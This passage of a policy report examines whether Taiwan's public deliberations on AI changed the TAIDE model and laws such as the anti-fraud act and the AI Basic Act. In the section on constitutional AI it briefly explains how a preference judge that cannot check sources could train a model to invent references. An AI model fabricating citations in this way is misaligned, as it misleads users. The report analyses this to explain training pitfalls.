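| Platforms should have the main responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should have the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
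| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | 89% | +2.6 |

Support for disclosing algorithms changed by far the most, falling by more than 25 percentage points from an overwhelming majority to a narrow one. Participants may have heard that disclosure would help scammers evade detection or expose trade secrets, but the published results don't explain the shift. It is the best evidence from any of the three exercises that discussion changed people's minds. Oddly, moda's summary of the survey left it out and instead highlighted the small rise in support for detection.

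That rise could easily be chance. If one in seven participants had switched to or from support, random variation alone would typically shift the result by about two points. The drop on algorithms is far too large to be chance. Some of the other falls probably reflect a general move away from extreme enthusiasm, as the organisers suggested.

moda reported that 85% wanted platforms to strengthen self-regulation, but slightly more people said the government should have the main responsibility. At least 71% must have agreed with both. The session's title presented them as alternatives, but people rated each proposal separately and so did not have to choose. A minister deciding between a voluntary code and a law would learn little from these two answers, though the support for fines and suspensions suggests that people wanted more than a voluntary code.

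The share of participants who saw a positive effect of AI on daily life also rose, from 67% to 77%, and the share who saw a negative one rose from 16% to 35%. Scores on factual questions improved by only about half a correct answer per person. Trust in moda rose from 59% to 68%, but some of that increase may have been politeness toward a ministry that had just asked for participants' opinions. No similar group took both surveys without joining the discussion, so it is hard to separate the effects of deliberation from those of the event itself.

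### How the three compare

| | Who took part | Preparation before the final answers | Who wrote the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Futures | Online volunteers, then mostly competition entrants and experts | Little for the poll, a day of discussion at the workshops | Mostly participants |
| Recursive Public | People in the organisers' networks | Online reading, and a meeting for some in Taiwan | Mostly participants, after the organisers' opening statements |
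| March 2024 assembly | People who answered random text messages, plus digital workers | A briefing, videos, group discussion and expert answers | Mostly the organisers |

The 2024 assembly invited people at random, so it has the best claim to represent the wider public. But more than 99% of the messages brought no valid response, and participants were unusually well educated, which reduces its advantage over the other two exercises. People who rarely use computers were underrepresented in all three. Some of OpenAI's other grant teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so this gap may well have affected the results.

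It also had the most specific results. A regulator could act on "Suspend the system until it passes review" more easily than on "AI-generated content should label its sources", which leaves almost every detail undecided. The drawback was that officials and academics decided which proposals people could rate. In the Polis exercises, participants could raise subjects that the organisers had missed, and many did, but few of their statements were precise enough to become a rule. The Recursive Public team had planned to combine the two approaches by having one group set the agenda and another work out the details. That still seems like a good idea, but it needs more time than OpenAI's grant allowed.

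The most consistent support was for telling people when they are dealing with AI. Participants in the Tainan workshop wanted compulsory marks, and after discussion nearly 90% of the 2024 participants still thought platforms should make users label AI-generated content. Because the two exercises were so different, their agreement is more convincing than a high percentage in one of them.

No authority had promised to carry out the results of any of the three assemblies. They reached L1 at best on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, the level at which the public informs a decision that somebody else makes. The organisers never asked whether Taiwan should have a national language model or how it should answer questions about the country's status. The March 2024 assembly spent its afternoon on the responsibilities of large platforms, and 23 days later the National Science and Technology Council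 released the first commercial version of TAIDE.

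## Whether public deliberation changed any AI model

Audrey Tang has said several times that the 2023 workshops in Taipei and Tainan changed TAIDE. In an undated talk, Tang said "we actually tuned our sovereign model" to the hopes and fears people expressed there, using constitutional AI. If so, it would be the best example in Taiwan of democratic input shaping a model with some democratic provenance. But the tuning is much less well documented than the workshops, and nobody seems to have published the principles, a record of the training or a test showing that TAIDE answered differently afterwards.

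### What would show influence

Showing that public deliberation changed a model requires tracing a statement from the deliberation to the model's answers. First, participants or organisers select the statement by a known rule, such as a vote. An editor then rewrites it as a principle, and the developer records using that principle in a particular training run. Finally, the developer puts the same questions to the new model and to one trained without the principle, and finds a difference in their answers that the principle would explain.

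If a workshop asks for a polite model and the finished model is polite, it might have been polite without the workshop. A developer can also train a model on a principle without any visible effect, because the model already followed the principle or because the rest of its training outweighed it.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Developers used to rely mostly on people to compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model does much of this work using a written list of principles:

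1. The model drafts an answer to a request.
2. A program picks a principle, often at random. The model criticises its draft by that principle and rewrites it.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many new requests, and a model judges which one fits a principle better.
5. These judgements train a second model, the preference model, to give each answer a score *r*. The scores are meant to predict the judgements, with the probability that answer A beats answer B equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.
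6. The developer trains the first model further to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

In the ministry's 2023 poll, 95% of voters supported the statement that AI-generated content should label its sources. The statement reads like a rule for publishers, so an editor has to rewrite it as an instruction a model can apply, such as "Choose the answer that makes clear which claims the user can check, and where."

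Suppose a pupil asks about Taiwan's drought of 2021. The draft answer explains that the government stopped irrigating some farmland, "according to a 2021 report by the Ministry of Agriculture". That ministry was still called the Council of Agriculture in 2021, so the source is at least misnamed and may not exist. A good critique would point out that the model was not given any such report. The rewritten answer would keep the fact about irrigation, remove the citation and suggest where the pupil could check.

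The later stage could teach the model the opposite. If one answer cites a convincing but invented report and another admits to having no source, a judge that can't look anything up may prefer the first answer. Thousands of such judgements would train the model to make up references, which the voters presumably didn't want. An engineer would have to notice this and either reword the principle or give the judge a way to check sources.

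Engineers make many other choices that participants never see, such as which requests the model practises on, which model acts as judge and how large the penalty in the last step should be. A large penalty leaves the model close to how it was before, whatever the public asked for. Removing duplicates also affects the result. When each rewrite uses one of 20 principles picked at random, each principle guides about 5% of the rewrites, so if an editor leaves in two versions of the rule about sources, that rule gets twice the influence of any other.

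Tang described the plan for the workshops similarly, saying that a long transcript of the norms people had agreed on would train a model that behaves "exactly the way the workshop's participants agreed that it should behave". Constitutional AI can move a model in the direction people asked for if the engineers interpret their requests well, but it doesn't guarantee an exact match.

### What supports the claim about TAIDE

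The science council that built TAIDE knew about the workshops, since its minister, Tsung-Tsong Wu, attended the second one. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, he described citizens as stakeholders in generative AI and welcomed the deliberation, but the ministry's account doesn't include any promise from him to use the results in TAIDE. Tang, whose ministry was not building the model, made that promise.

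Tang gave the most specific account in a meeting that seems to date from late 2023, recorded in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*. Tang said that "we're now using the transcript of those videos to constitutionally align TAIDE". Deger Turan of the institute asked whether this meant "Anthropic-style", and Tang's reply suggested that it did. Tang added that people had done a lot of careful reading and summarising to prepare the transcript, and that the original video contained much more nuance. People had therefore already interpreted the material before any engineer became involved.

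In 2024 Tang told another meeting that workshop participants had co-created constitutional documents for training TAIDE, and that a pilot model was already available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Tang also spoke of giving "constitutional guidelines" to the science minister's language model.

These statements are fairly good evidence that the ministry prepared some kind of constitution. Tang ran the ministry and described the work soon after the workshops, with staff in the room. A constitution was also part of the plan, and Yen-Lin Huang, who worked on the project, described the search for an "AI Constitution" in a speech that autumn. In *Democratizing AI*, Huang (2023) also said that the deliberation data would go online, with participants' permission, for AI developers to use. The ministry published results from the poll and workshops, but the constitution doesn't appear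 to be public.

Tang's statement is the only evidence on whether the science council trained TAIDE with the public's input. Tang was in a position to know, but was speaking about another agency's work.

### What TAIDE's own documents contain

The TAIDE team's description of the Llama 3 version, copied in *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF*, is detailed enough to include the learning rates. It covers continued pretraining and then three passes through the fine-tuning examples, with the stated purpose of enabling the model to answer questions in Traditional Chinese. It doesn't mention the workshops, a list of principles, critiques or a preference model.

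A constitution could still have influenced the model if the team used workshop principles to write or revise its fine-tuning examples about "Taiwanese values", as in the first half of constitutional AI. The team promised to release these examples, which might have settled the question. But in June 2026 TAIDE's public page still had only two datasets, one with the 500 test questions on office tasks and one with 140 entries from October 2023.

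TAIDE's slides from around April 2024 have a heading on aligning the model with Taiwanese values, but they don't explain who chose the values. The team also suggested that users instruct the Llama 3 model to help people from the standpoint of a Taiwanese person. Anyone running the model can change or delete that instruction, so it is a much weaker way to set values than training.

Other official accounts don't support Tang's claim. In a May 2024 press release on TAIDE's first year, NCHC credited professors, two state research centres and industry partners, but did not mention the public. The omission is weak evidence, because press releases leave out most technical details. But a government that had let its citizens help write a constitution for its national model would normally publicize it.

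The Control Yuan investigated the digital ministry and the science council and found that they coordinated poorly at about the time of the workshops. After a joint meeting on 9 August 2023, 17 days before the first workshop, the ministry supplied about 1,692 datasets for TAIDE. The TAIDE team used none of them, the ministry didn't know what had happened to them, and the science council gave it little feedback. The team might have been more likely to use a constitution, which is much shorter, but the episode shows that it did not necessarily use what the ministry sent.

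The project also had few staff. It had six full-time engineers in its first phase and two in its second, while the number of part-time researchers fell from 32 to 22. The Control Yuan was mainly interested in data, copyright and computing power, so it is not surprising that its report doesn't mention a constitution.

### One model or two constitutions

Tang's accounts of the result are also hard to reconcile. Tang once described merging different viewpoints into shared narratives that developers could use to tune a model. But Tang has said that Taipei and Tainan had very different expectations of AI, and that the workshops produced different constitutions "city by city". In December 2025 the Taipei Times quoted Tang as saying that Taiwan has "civic AI trained by each language community", rather than one sovereign model that unifies everyone's ideas.

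The TAIDE team released its sovereign model in different sizes, but not in separate versions for Taipei and Tainan. If people in the two cities wanted different things from the model, someone had to combine their wishes or choose between them. There is no public record of who did this or how.

The main disagreement the organisers recorded was over categories in the ministry's competition, which has little to do with how a model should answer. Calls for public hearings and company review committees are also hard to turn into principles for a chatbot. The people writing a constitution from this material would have had to supply much of the content themselves.

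Tang has also called TAIDE "collectively tuned by the Taiwanese people". That would overstate public involvement even if every workshop proposal had gone into the model, because 95 people took part and most of them had entered the same competition.

If the team still has its files, it could test the claim by fine-tuning two copies of the same model, one with the constitution and one without, and asking both about the subjects that came up in the workshops. Outsiders can't do this with what is public. TAIDE's page has the 7B model from before and after its chat training, but that training changed so much at once that any difference could come from something other than the constitution. The team's own test of office tasks would probably miss any effect.

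### Anthropic's experiment of 2023

Anthropic and CIP did publish most of this evidence for an American model. Their experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, appeared in October 2023, weeks after the Taiwanese workshops. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is still a useful example of how to document public influence.

About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, used Polis to submit 1,127 statements about what rules an AI should follow and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two groups, which agreed on most statements. The project's staff turned the statements with support in both groups into principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

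Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own, a comparison that is missing for TAIDE. The two models scored equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. Their answers also reflected similar political opinions. The main difference was on a test of social bias, which includes questions such as which of two people is bad at maths when the text gives no way to know. A biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, disability and religion.

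In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang summarised this by saying that the "people's AI" was as capable as the default model designed by full-time experts, and fairer. This is broadly right, but "fairer" refers to one benchmark, and the other model was a research model that Anthropic had trained for the comparison. The experiment also can't show which statement made the difference, because Anthropic changed the whole constitution at once.

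| | TAIDE | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the public said | Published poll results and workshop summaries | Published statements and votes |
| The principles | Tang says they exist, but no text appears to be public | Published |
| Use in training | Tang's word only | Documented by the developer |
| Change in answers | No published test | Less social bias, little other change |

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights taken from the experiment. This is a documented case of public input reaching a widely used model, but it involves only one principle, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a test of what that principle changed.

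OpenAI has used public input less directly. In August 2025 it compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages as a result. OpenAI uses the document in training, so the changes may well have reached its released models, but it hasn't shown how those models behaved before and after the changes. In both cases the company decided which suggestions to accept.

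### The AI evaluation centre

The public could also influence models by helping to decide how the government tests them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023. For Taiwan, public input on testing may be more promising than input on training, because the government can test foreign chatbots as well as TAIDE without access to their parameters.

The National Institute of Cyber Security, which Tang chaired, had already begun working on evaluations of AI systems, starting with translation. Tang told the committee on generative AI that the centre would look at how models "confabulate or perpetrate epistemic injustices" (roughly, that they make things up or treat some people's knowledge as less credible than others'). It would also work with Taiwan's many national languages. In 2024 the ministry listed safety, accuracy, reliability and fairness as its principles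 for trustworthy AI.

Tang said the aim was to identify such patterns and halt them. The centre can identify them, but these plans did not oblige developers to submit a model, fix a fault or withdraw a product. A bad result could still embarrass a company or put off a government buyer. Progress also seems to have been slow. In September 2024, according to the Control Yuan, a cabinet committee was still asking the ministry to report on its AI evaluation and verification tools.

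Most participants in the March 2024 assembly wanted something much stronger, with the government suspending systems that fail its standards.

After that assembly, the Ministry of Digital Affairs planned a meeting for late April to check whether its existing evaluations matched "societal expectations". Tang also presented the assembly's conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the ministry's *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. These were real attempts to pass on what people had said, but there seems to be no published test criterion traceable to an assembly, and no sign that a company changed a model because of one.

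Such a criterion would be fairly easy to write. The ministry could turn the poll's statement about sources into several hundred questions, count how often each model cites a document that doesn't exist, and publish the results. It could also have tested TAIDE against the workshops' constitution, since it was responsible for evaluating that model's trustworthiness from the start.

Experts would have to write most of the questions, but some decisions about a test, such as how much each language counts, are suitable for the public. Suppose a test has 900 questions in Mandarin and 100 in Hakka, and a model gets 90% of the Mandarin questions right but only 30% of the Hakka ones. Its score is 84% if every question counts equally and 60% if both languages count equally.

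## Whether public deliberation changed Taiwan's AI law

Officials have more practice at turning public requests into legal clauses than into training data, so deliberation should have had a better chance of changing Taiwan's laws than its language models. It might have influenced two laws. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 requires online platforms to act against scam advertisements, including those that use AI to fake a famous person's face. The AI Basic Act of December 2025 sets principles for the government's approach to AI. The March 2024 assembly may have made the anti-fraud law easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that it changed the text. Opposition legislators and human rights groups seem to have influenced the AI Basic Act more than any deliberation did.

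Public input can influence a law to different degrees:

- **Agenda:** the government takes up a subject because the public raised it.
- **Adoption:** drafters add, remove or change a clause because of what people said.
- **Support:** a plan that officials already had becomes easier to pass or defend.
- **None:** the law would have had the same text and the same backing anyway.

Dates can rule out influence on the agenda, and comparing drafts can show whether adoption is plausible. Support is much harder to test, because officials can cite a favourable result afterwards whether or not they needed it.

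### The anti-fraud law and the assembly of March 2024

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) held its online assembly on AI and information integrity on 23 March 2024. The cabinet approved its anti-fraud package 47 days later, on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, 2024, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*). The legislature passed the anti-fraud bill on 12 July (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). This is very fast for a new law, and the dates alone make a link to the assembly look plausible.

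But most of the law covers matters the assembly never discussed. According to Li Chih-chiang's *解析打詐專法* (2025), it deals with the three main channels for fraud, which are finance, telecommunications and the internet. Banks, for example, must watch for suspicious accounts and help return money to victims. A bill covering so many industries takes a long time to prepare, so officials had probably done much of the work before 23 March.

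The duties on advertising platforms are closer to what the participants discussed:

| What participants favoured | Nearest provision for advertising platforms |
|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | Advertisements must disclose AI-generated or deepfaked images of people |
| Heavy fines for platforms whose misuse of AI does harm | Fines of up to NT$25 million (US$780,000) for failing to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of official notice |
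| Suspension of AI systems that break standards, until they pass review | Possible suspension of a platform's service, in the cabinet's proposal |
| A unique anonymous digital ID for every user | Identity checks on those who place or pay for advertisements |
| Certification and trust ratings for AI and platforms | A fraud-prevention plan and a transparency report |
| More say for users and citizens in evaluating platforms | None |

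The law comes closest to the participants' proposals on labels, but it covers only advertisements that show people, while participants wanted labels on AI-generated content in general. Participants also proposed an anonymous ID, which would let a platform recognise an account without revealing its owner. The ministry's verification rules instead require advertisers to show who they are, for instance with an identity document and a digital signature or a video call.

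Participants also worried that fines might be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules, and asked how the government could enforce them against foreign companies. The maximum fine, reported in September 2024 in *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024), is tiny for Google or Meta. Repeated fines would add up, and losing access to the Taiwanese market would hurt more, so the law has some force. But the size of the fine doesn't suggest that drafters started from this worry.

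The drafters also had other models. The law applies only to platforms above a certain scale, judged by the risk of scam advertisements and by whether more than 5% of Taiwan's population (about 1.2 million people) visits each month. In explaining this threshold, moda cites Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023.

They could also build on Taiwanese law. The government had already adopted two anti-fraud programmes and amended five laws, according to a Control Yuan study. Since 2023, one of those laws, on investment advice, had required online investment advertisements to identify who was behind them. It also made platforms that broke the rules share liability for victims' losses. The 2024 law extended parts of this approach to other kinds of advertisements, so the assembly did not originate the idea of disclosure or platform responsibility.

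In its report on the event, the Ministry of Digital Affairs wrote that the collected opinions of the public and the AI companies "will also correspond to" the cabinet's recently proposed draft. It described the disclosure of deepfakes as "in line with public expectations". Both phrases describe agreement between the public and the bill, but neither identifies a clause that officials wrote because of the assembly. Audrey Tang has since made a stronger claim, presenting the law as a result of the assembly.

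Tang ran the ministry until May 2024 and may know of changes that never reached the public record. If a draft of the advertising clauses from before 23 March lacked the rule on deepfakes, Tang's account would become much more convincing. Without such a draft, "support" is the most that the evidence allows. Such support would still help a government that wants to regulate large foreign companies, since it could tell them that a large majority of a cross-section of the public still favoured fines after discussing them.

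### Whether scam advertisements fell because of the law

Tang has also reported a steep fall in scam advertisements since then. The fall may well be real, but several things happened at about the same time, so its cause is hard to identify.

In late May 2024, before the law passed, moda opened a mailbox for public figures to report advertisements that used their faces. By the end of August it had arrangements with 44 of them, and some said the impersonation was starting to come under control, according to a ministry statement carried by the Tainan City Government. The rules requiring removal within 24 hours came only in September, so fines under those rules can't explain the early improvement. However, the platforms knew a law was coming and may have acted early.

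The companies also took their own measures. Google began verifying advertisers worldwide in 2020, and in 2022 it began accepting advertisements for financial services in Taiwan only from authorised firms. In 2023 the messaging company LINE began looking for accounts involved in investment fraud, and it had suspended 10,400 by the end of July 2024, as Liu Wen-yu (劉玟妤) reported for 鉅亨網. Meta said it was using AI to detect scams.

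The Control Yuan's study found that telecommunications and internet fraud had reached a record of more than 20,000 cases in 2023, and some fall from a record is likely even if nobody does anything. Fewer scam advertisements also don't necessarily mean less fraud, because criminals can move to private chats, where no advertising rule applies.

A better test would compare the monthly number of scam advertisements on the same platforms in Taiwan and in similar countries, before and after the September rules. If the number fell much more in Taiwan, the law would explain much of the drop there. Even then, the comparison would not show that the assembly had shaped the law.

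### How the AI Basic Act reached the legislature

The idea of an AI law is older than any of the public deliberations on AI. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, proposed one with 20 colleagues in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) introduced another in September 2022, according to Chang Chung-hsin's *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026). In July 2023 the vice premier, Cheng Wen-tsan, said that the government was drafting a basic law and expected to have it ready that September, the Taipei Times reported, although moda's account of the Act's history dates the cabinet's planning to 2024. moda's first workshops on AI began seven weeks after Cheng's announcement, so they can't have put the subject on the agenda.

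Kuomintang (KMT) legislators announced their own bill in March 2024, days after the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. One of them, Wu Tsung-hsien, wanted a legal basis for an AI system with "distinct Taiwanese characteristics", according to the Taipei Times. That is an argument for democratic, or at least national, provenance. Wu also hoped the law would calm fears about jobs and encourage the public to embrace AI. Those aims involve persuading the public more than asking for its ideas.

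The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) published the government's draft on 15 July 2024. Anyone could comment until 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legislative Yuan adopted Artificial Intelligence Basic Act including design requirement*. The council sent a version to the cabinet on 22 October. In February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to moda, because that ministry was responsible for AI risk and data governance. The cabinet approved moda's version on 28 August, and the legislature passed the Act on 23 December. By then legislators had submitted as many as 14 alternative versions, according to Chuang and Kuo's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*.

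The cabinet's bill came almost two years later than Cheng had promised. Consultation explains little of the delay. The council took 99 days from publishing its draft to sending the cabinet a new one, including the 60 days for comments. The cabinet approved the bill after ten more months inside the government. This case offers hardly any evidence that public input makes a threatened democracy too slow, though it may do so in other cases.

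### vTaiwan's discussion of the Act

vTaiwan also took up the AI Basic Act. It appears among the topics for 2024 in the slides by Lin and colleagues, although somebody must have either planned it early or updated the slides later, since they bear the date December 2023.

The volunteers held a small discussion meeting on 20 December 2024 and wrote a report on it. They planned to use the report at a session that the National Human Rights Commission held with non-governmental organisations on 31 March 2025, according to g0v's *3/31 監察院國家人權委員會分眾座談*. When the commission asked what the groups had done about the draft Act, the only answer recorded from vTaiwan was that it had used a discussion method called "read the room".

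The December meeting was poorly timed. The council had closed its consultation three months earlier and had already sent its draft to the cabinet. There was still time to influence moda's version, but no ministry had brought the topic to vTaiwan in the way Jaclyn Tsai used to, and the notes don't mention an official who had agreed to respond. In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, vTaiwan contributor Peter Jia Wei Cui acknowledged that it was still difficult to rebuild a connection with the government.

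Cui also listed points of agreement from vTaiwan's earlier deliberation on AI and human rights, including that AI systems should be more sensitive to culture. The Act has a similar aim, that training data and output should reflect the nation's diverse cultural values. But TAIDE's developers wanted that before the deliberation, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The participants also demanded public scrutiny of source code and training topics. That demand is more unusual, so its inclusion in the Act would have been better evidence, but the Act does not contain it.

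### What changed between the drafts

The written comments from civil society were more specific than anything vTaiwan produced, and several of them match later changes.

The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal organisation, compared the council's draft to a train that could accelerate but had no brakes. It objected that the draft named no lead authority and set no deadline for revising other laws. Under the draft, regulators "may" issue risk standards, so they could also choose not to. The draft also exempted research and development from liability rules, and the foundation feared that companies could escape responsibility by describing a product as still under test.

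The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* focused on a clause requiring officials to interpret other laws so as not to hinder new technology. The association thought this could weaken laws on personal data, finance and medical devices. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, was friendlier to the draft. Its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024) supported the draft's principles but called for a definition of risk that included human rights and a ban on systems whose risks could not be reduced.

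| Comment on the 2024 draft | Later result |
|---|---|
| Name a lead authority | Opposition legislators added the NSTC |
| Set a deadline for revising other laws | Two years in the final Act |
| Oblige regulators to write risk rules | The Act changed "may" to "shall", but only as risk management requires |
| Narrow the exemption for research | The cabinet excluded real-world tests and products offered to users |
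| Drop the clause favouring new technology | The cabinet left it out, but legislators added a similar one |
| Count human rights as part of risk, and ban uses whose risks can't be reduced | Both are in moda's 2026 risk framework, with limits on the ban |
| Give people rights they can enforce, and list forbidden uses | Neither is in the Act |
| Keep a public register of the government's AI systems | Not in the Act |

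The narrower research exemption is the change most likely to have come from a comment. The foundation had described the loophole, and the cabinet's text closed most of it. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) lists this among the main differences from the council's draft and describes the draft as otherwise only slightly revised. But the EU's AI Act also excludes tests in real-world conditions from its research exemption. Taiwanese drafters had good reason to read that law and could have taken the idea from it.

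Precedent may also explain the deadline. The foundation itself pointed out that Taiwan's basic laws on communications and the ocean gave the government two years to revise other rules.

Law firms don't entirely agree on what the cabinet added. Lee and Li's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act Comparison* credits the cabinet's version with mechanisms for remedies, compensation and insurance when high-risk AI does harm. But TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024) found provisions on remedies, indemnity and insurance in the council's earlier draft. The cabinet may have made these provisions clearer, but it didn't introduce them after the consultation.

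According to Chang, the final version of the clause favouring new technology came from two groups of legislators and was not in the cabinet's draft. Ju-Chun Ko, the KMT legislator who has also tested models' answers about Taiwan, led one of the groups. Officials may therefore have accepted the association's objection, and elected politicians then reversed the result. The final clause gives priority to promoting new technology and services when rules on AI conflict with other rules, as long as this fits the Act's basic principles. Chang doubts that it can override more specific laws such as the Copyright Act. If he is right, the association's fears were somewhat exaggerated, but lawyers will probably have to argue about it case by case.

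Legislators also gave critics some of what they wanted. Members of the opposition KMT and TPP wrote the NSTC into the Act as lead authority over the objections of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). The DPP argued that basic laws traditionally don't name a lead authority. The foundation and the opposition agreed on this point, although the opposition also had its own reasons to limit the cabinet's freedom.

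### What the Act requires

The Act has 20 articles, almost all of them addressed to the government. Its text lists seven principles for the development and use of AI:

1. sustainability and well-being
2. human autonomy
3. privacy and data governance
4. security and safety
5. transparency and explainability
6. fairness and non-discrimination
7. accountability

The council's draft had the same seven principles. The Act places no immediate duties on companies, as Baker McKenzie noted, because each industry's regulator is to set the detailed obligations. The digital ministry supplies a common method for classifying risks, and the health ministry, for instance, then writes the rules for medical AI. High-risk products must carry warnings, and the government must decide who is liable for the harm they cause.

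Agencies must also assess the risks when they use AI themselves. The 2024 draft also required this, but the human rights association had complained that it did not specify procedures for government projects, including the use of generative AI to draft criminal rulings and a system that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. The Act still leaves the procedures to each agency.

The law provides for public participation in two places. Officials must consult interest groups, industry, academics, civic organisations and legal experts when they develop tools for evaluating AI. The premier must also convene a national AI strategy committee, which includes representatives of AI-related civic groups alongside experts, companies, ministers and local government leaders. The committee meets at least once a year and reviews the national guidelines for AI development.

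The cabinet had not wanted this committee. According to Chang, it told the legislature in May 2025 that existing meetings between ministries could handle urgent AI problems. Legislators insisted, so civic groups owe their seats to the opposition majority, not to the ministry that had run the public assemblies. The Act doesn't specify how many seats they get or who chooses the groups, and it doesn't require a citizens' assembly or anything like one.

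The Act therefore gives ordinary people no right to start a deliberation or to receive a response to its results. Both provisions are only advisory (L1) on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues.

### The risk framework of July 2026

The main rule issued under the Act so far appears to be moda's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), or AI risk classification framework. The ministry published it on 7 July 2026, having aimed for the first quarter of the year. The framework covers civilian uses of AI and lists 20 types of risk, from security flaws and discrimination to job losses and "cognitive warfare" (the manipulation of public opinion). Regulators list how their industry uses AI, identify the risks, judge how serious they are, and choose a response.

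A labour official assessing a program that ranks job applicants would first describe what it does and whom it affects, then mark discrimination as a possible risk. Next, the official would ask whether the program could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. The framework gives systematic unequal treatment in recruitment as an example of serious harm to basic rights, so the program would probably count as high-risk.

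At this stage the official has to ignore existing protections, such as laws against employment discrimination, and checks whether they are sufficient only when deciding on a response. This order is sensible because it keeps a regulator from calling a dangerous system low-risk merely because a law against the danger exists. For a high-risk use, the regulator must require warnings and establish liability and a route to compensation. It can also demand an outside audit or approval in advance.

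Access Now's suggestions reappear in the framework, which counts harm to human rights as a risk. Under the framework, the regulator should restrict or ban a use if no available technique can reduce a serious risk enough. This is close to what Access Now asked for, although the ban needs a basis in another law. International standards contain similar ideas, and moda says it consulted them, so here too the match doesn't prove influence.

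The public's role is vague. In the reading guide, moda directs people who want to raise concerns about AI to an explanation of how stakeholders can take part, but that explanation is a short paragraph about cooperation with industry, academia and other fields, with no procedure or address. The checklist for regulators recommends discussing each assessment with the people concerned but doesn't require it, so a labour official could classify the recruitment program without talking to anyone who had applied for a job through it.

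Regulators also have to consider what society would lose by not using AI. This is reasonable, since refusing a useful medical system can lead to deaths. But companies can usually document the benefits of AI better than applicants can document a rejection that no one explained to them, so the lack of a duty to consult matters more.

More rules are due. Baker McKenzie lists deadlines of six months for assessing the government's existing AI systems, 12 months for rules on their use, and 24 months for revising other laws. Only the 24-month deadline is in the Act, so the others presumably come from the resolutions that legislators passed with it. The last deadline is in January 2028, so the public has some time to influence the detailed rules, which will affect people much more directly than the seven principles.

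### Whether the public was heard

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* describes a cooperative process in which the council consulted industry, government and academia, legislators held several public hearings from April 2025, and the ministry visited legislators to discuss their proposals. It doesn't mention vTaiwan or the ministry's own assemblies, although they would have been useful evidence that the government had listened to ordinary people.

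Civil society groups had access to officials but were less satisfied with the results. Access Now thanked the council for consulting and asked for further rounds as the text developed. Amnesty International's Taiwanese branch told the human rights commission that it had taken its comments to a cabinet minister. While the parties were negotiating the final text, the Judicial Reform Foundation objected in *Is Anyone There?* that the draft still put technological development first. It wanted people to have enforceable rights, including a right to an explanation of automated decisions and a right to take part in making policy, but none of these became law.

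Not all the groups wanted more regulation. At the commission's session, the Open Culture Foundation warned that legislating first often has bad effects and preferred principles that develop from the bottom up. A vague Act with few immediate duties may suit that view better than the Judicial Reform Foundation's.

No major industry association seems to have complained publicly that it was ignored. Companies had less reason to complain, because the Act offers them subsidies and tax incentives and imposes no immediate obligations. The large foreign platforms had also met moda on 17 April 2024, less than four weeks after the assembly, and told the ministry they were willing to submit their models for evaluation. They could discuss the public's proposals directly with officials, which most of the 447 people who made those proposals could not do.

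The main parties argued mostly about institutions. The DPP opposed naming a lead authority, and the KMT and the TPP used their majority to name one. Both agencies advised against some clauses that those two parties kept. None of the three parties seems to have cited the lack of public deliberation as a reason to support or oppose the Act.

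## Security restrictions on Chinese AI and the room for public debate

By the time Taiwan passed the AI Basic Act, it had already restricted Chinese AI under other laws. The public had some say over one of these restrictions and almost none over the rest. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) posted a proposed ban on risky products in government offices on the Join website for two months, and the legislature later passed it. The interior ministry blocked Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), a social media app with about three million Taiwanese users, by an order that took effect the same day. Although the app is not a chatbot, the block shows how far the government will go when it considers Chinese software dangerous.

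| Date | Measure | Legal basis | Who decided | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Limits on products that endanger national cybersecurity | Cyber Security Management Act | Cabinet | Government bodies, public schools, state enterprises |
| 31 January and 3 February 2025 | Ban on DeepSeek | The 2019 limits | moda, then the premier | The same bodies |
| 29 August 2025, in force 1 December | The 2019 limits become law | Amended Cyber Security Management Act | Legislature | Government agencies, and other bodies if their regulator decides so |
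| 4 December 2025 | One-year block on Xiaohongshu | Article 42 of the anti-fraud law | Interior ministry | Internet providers |
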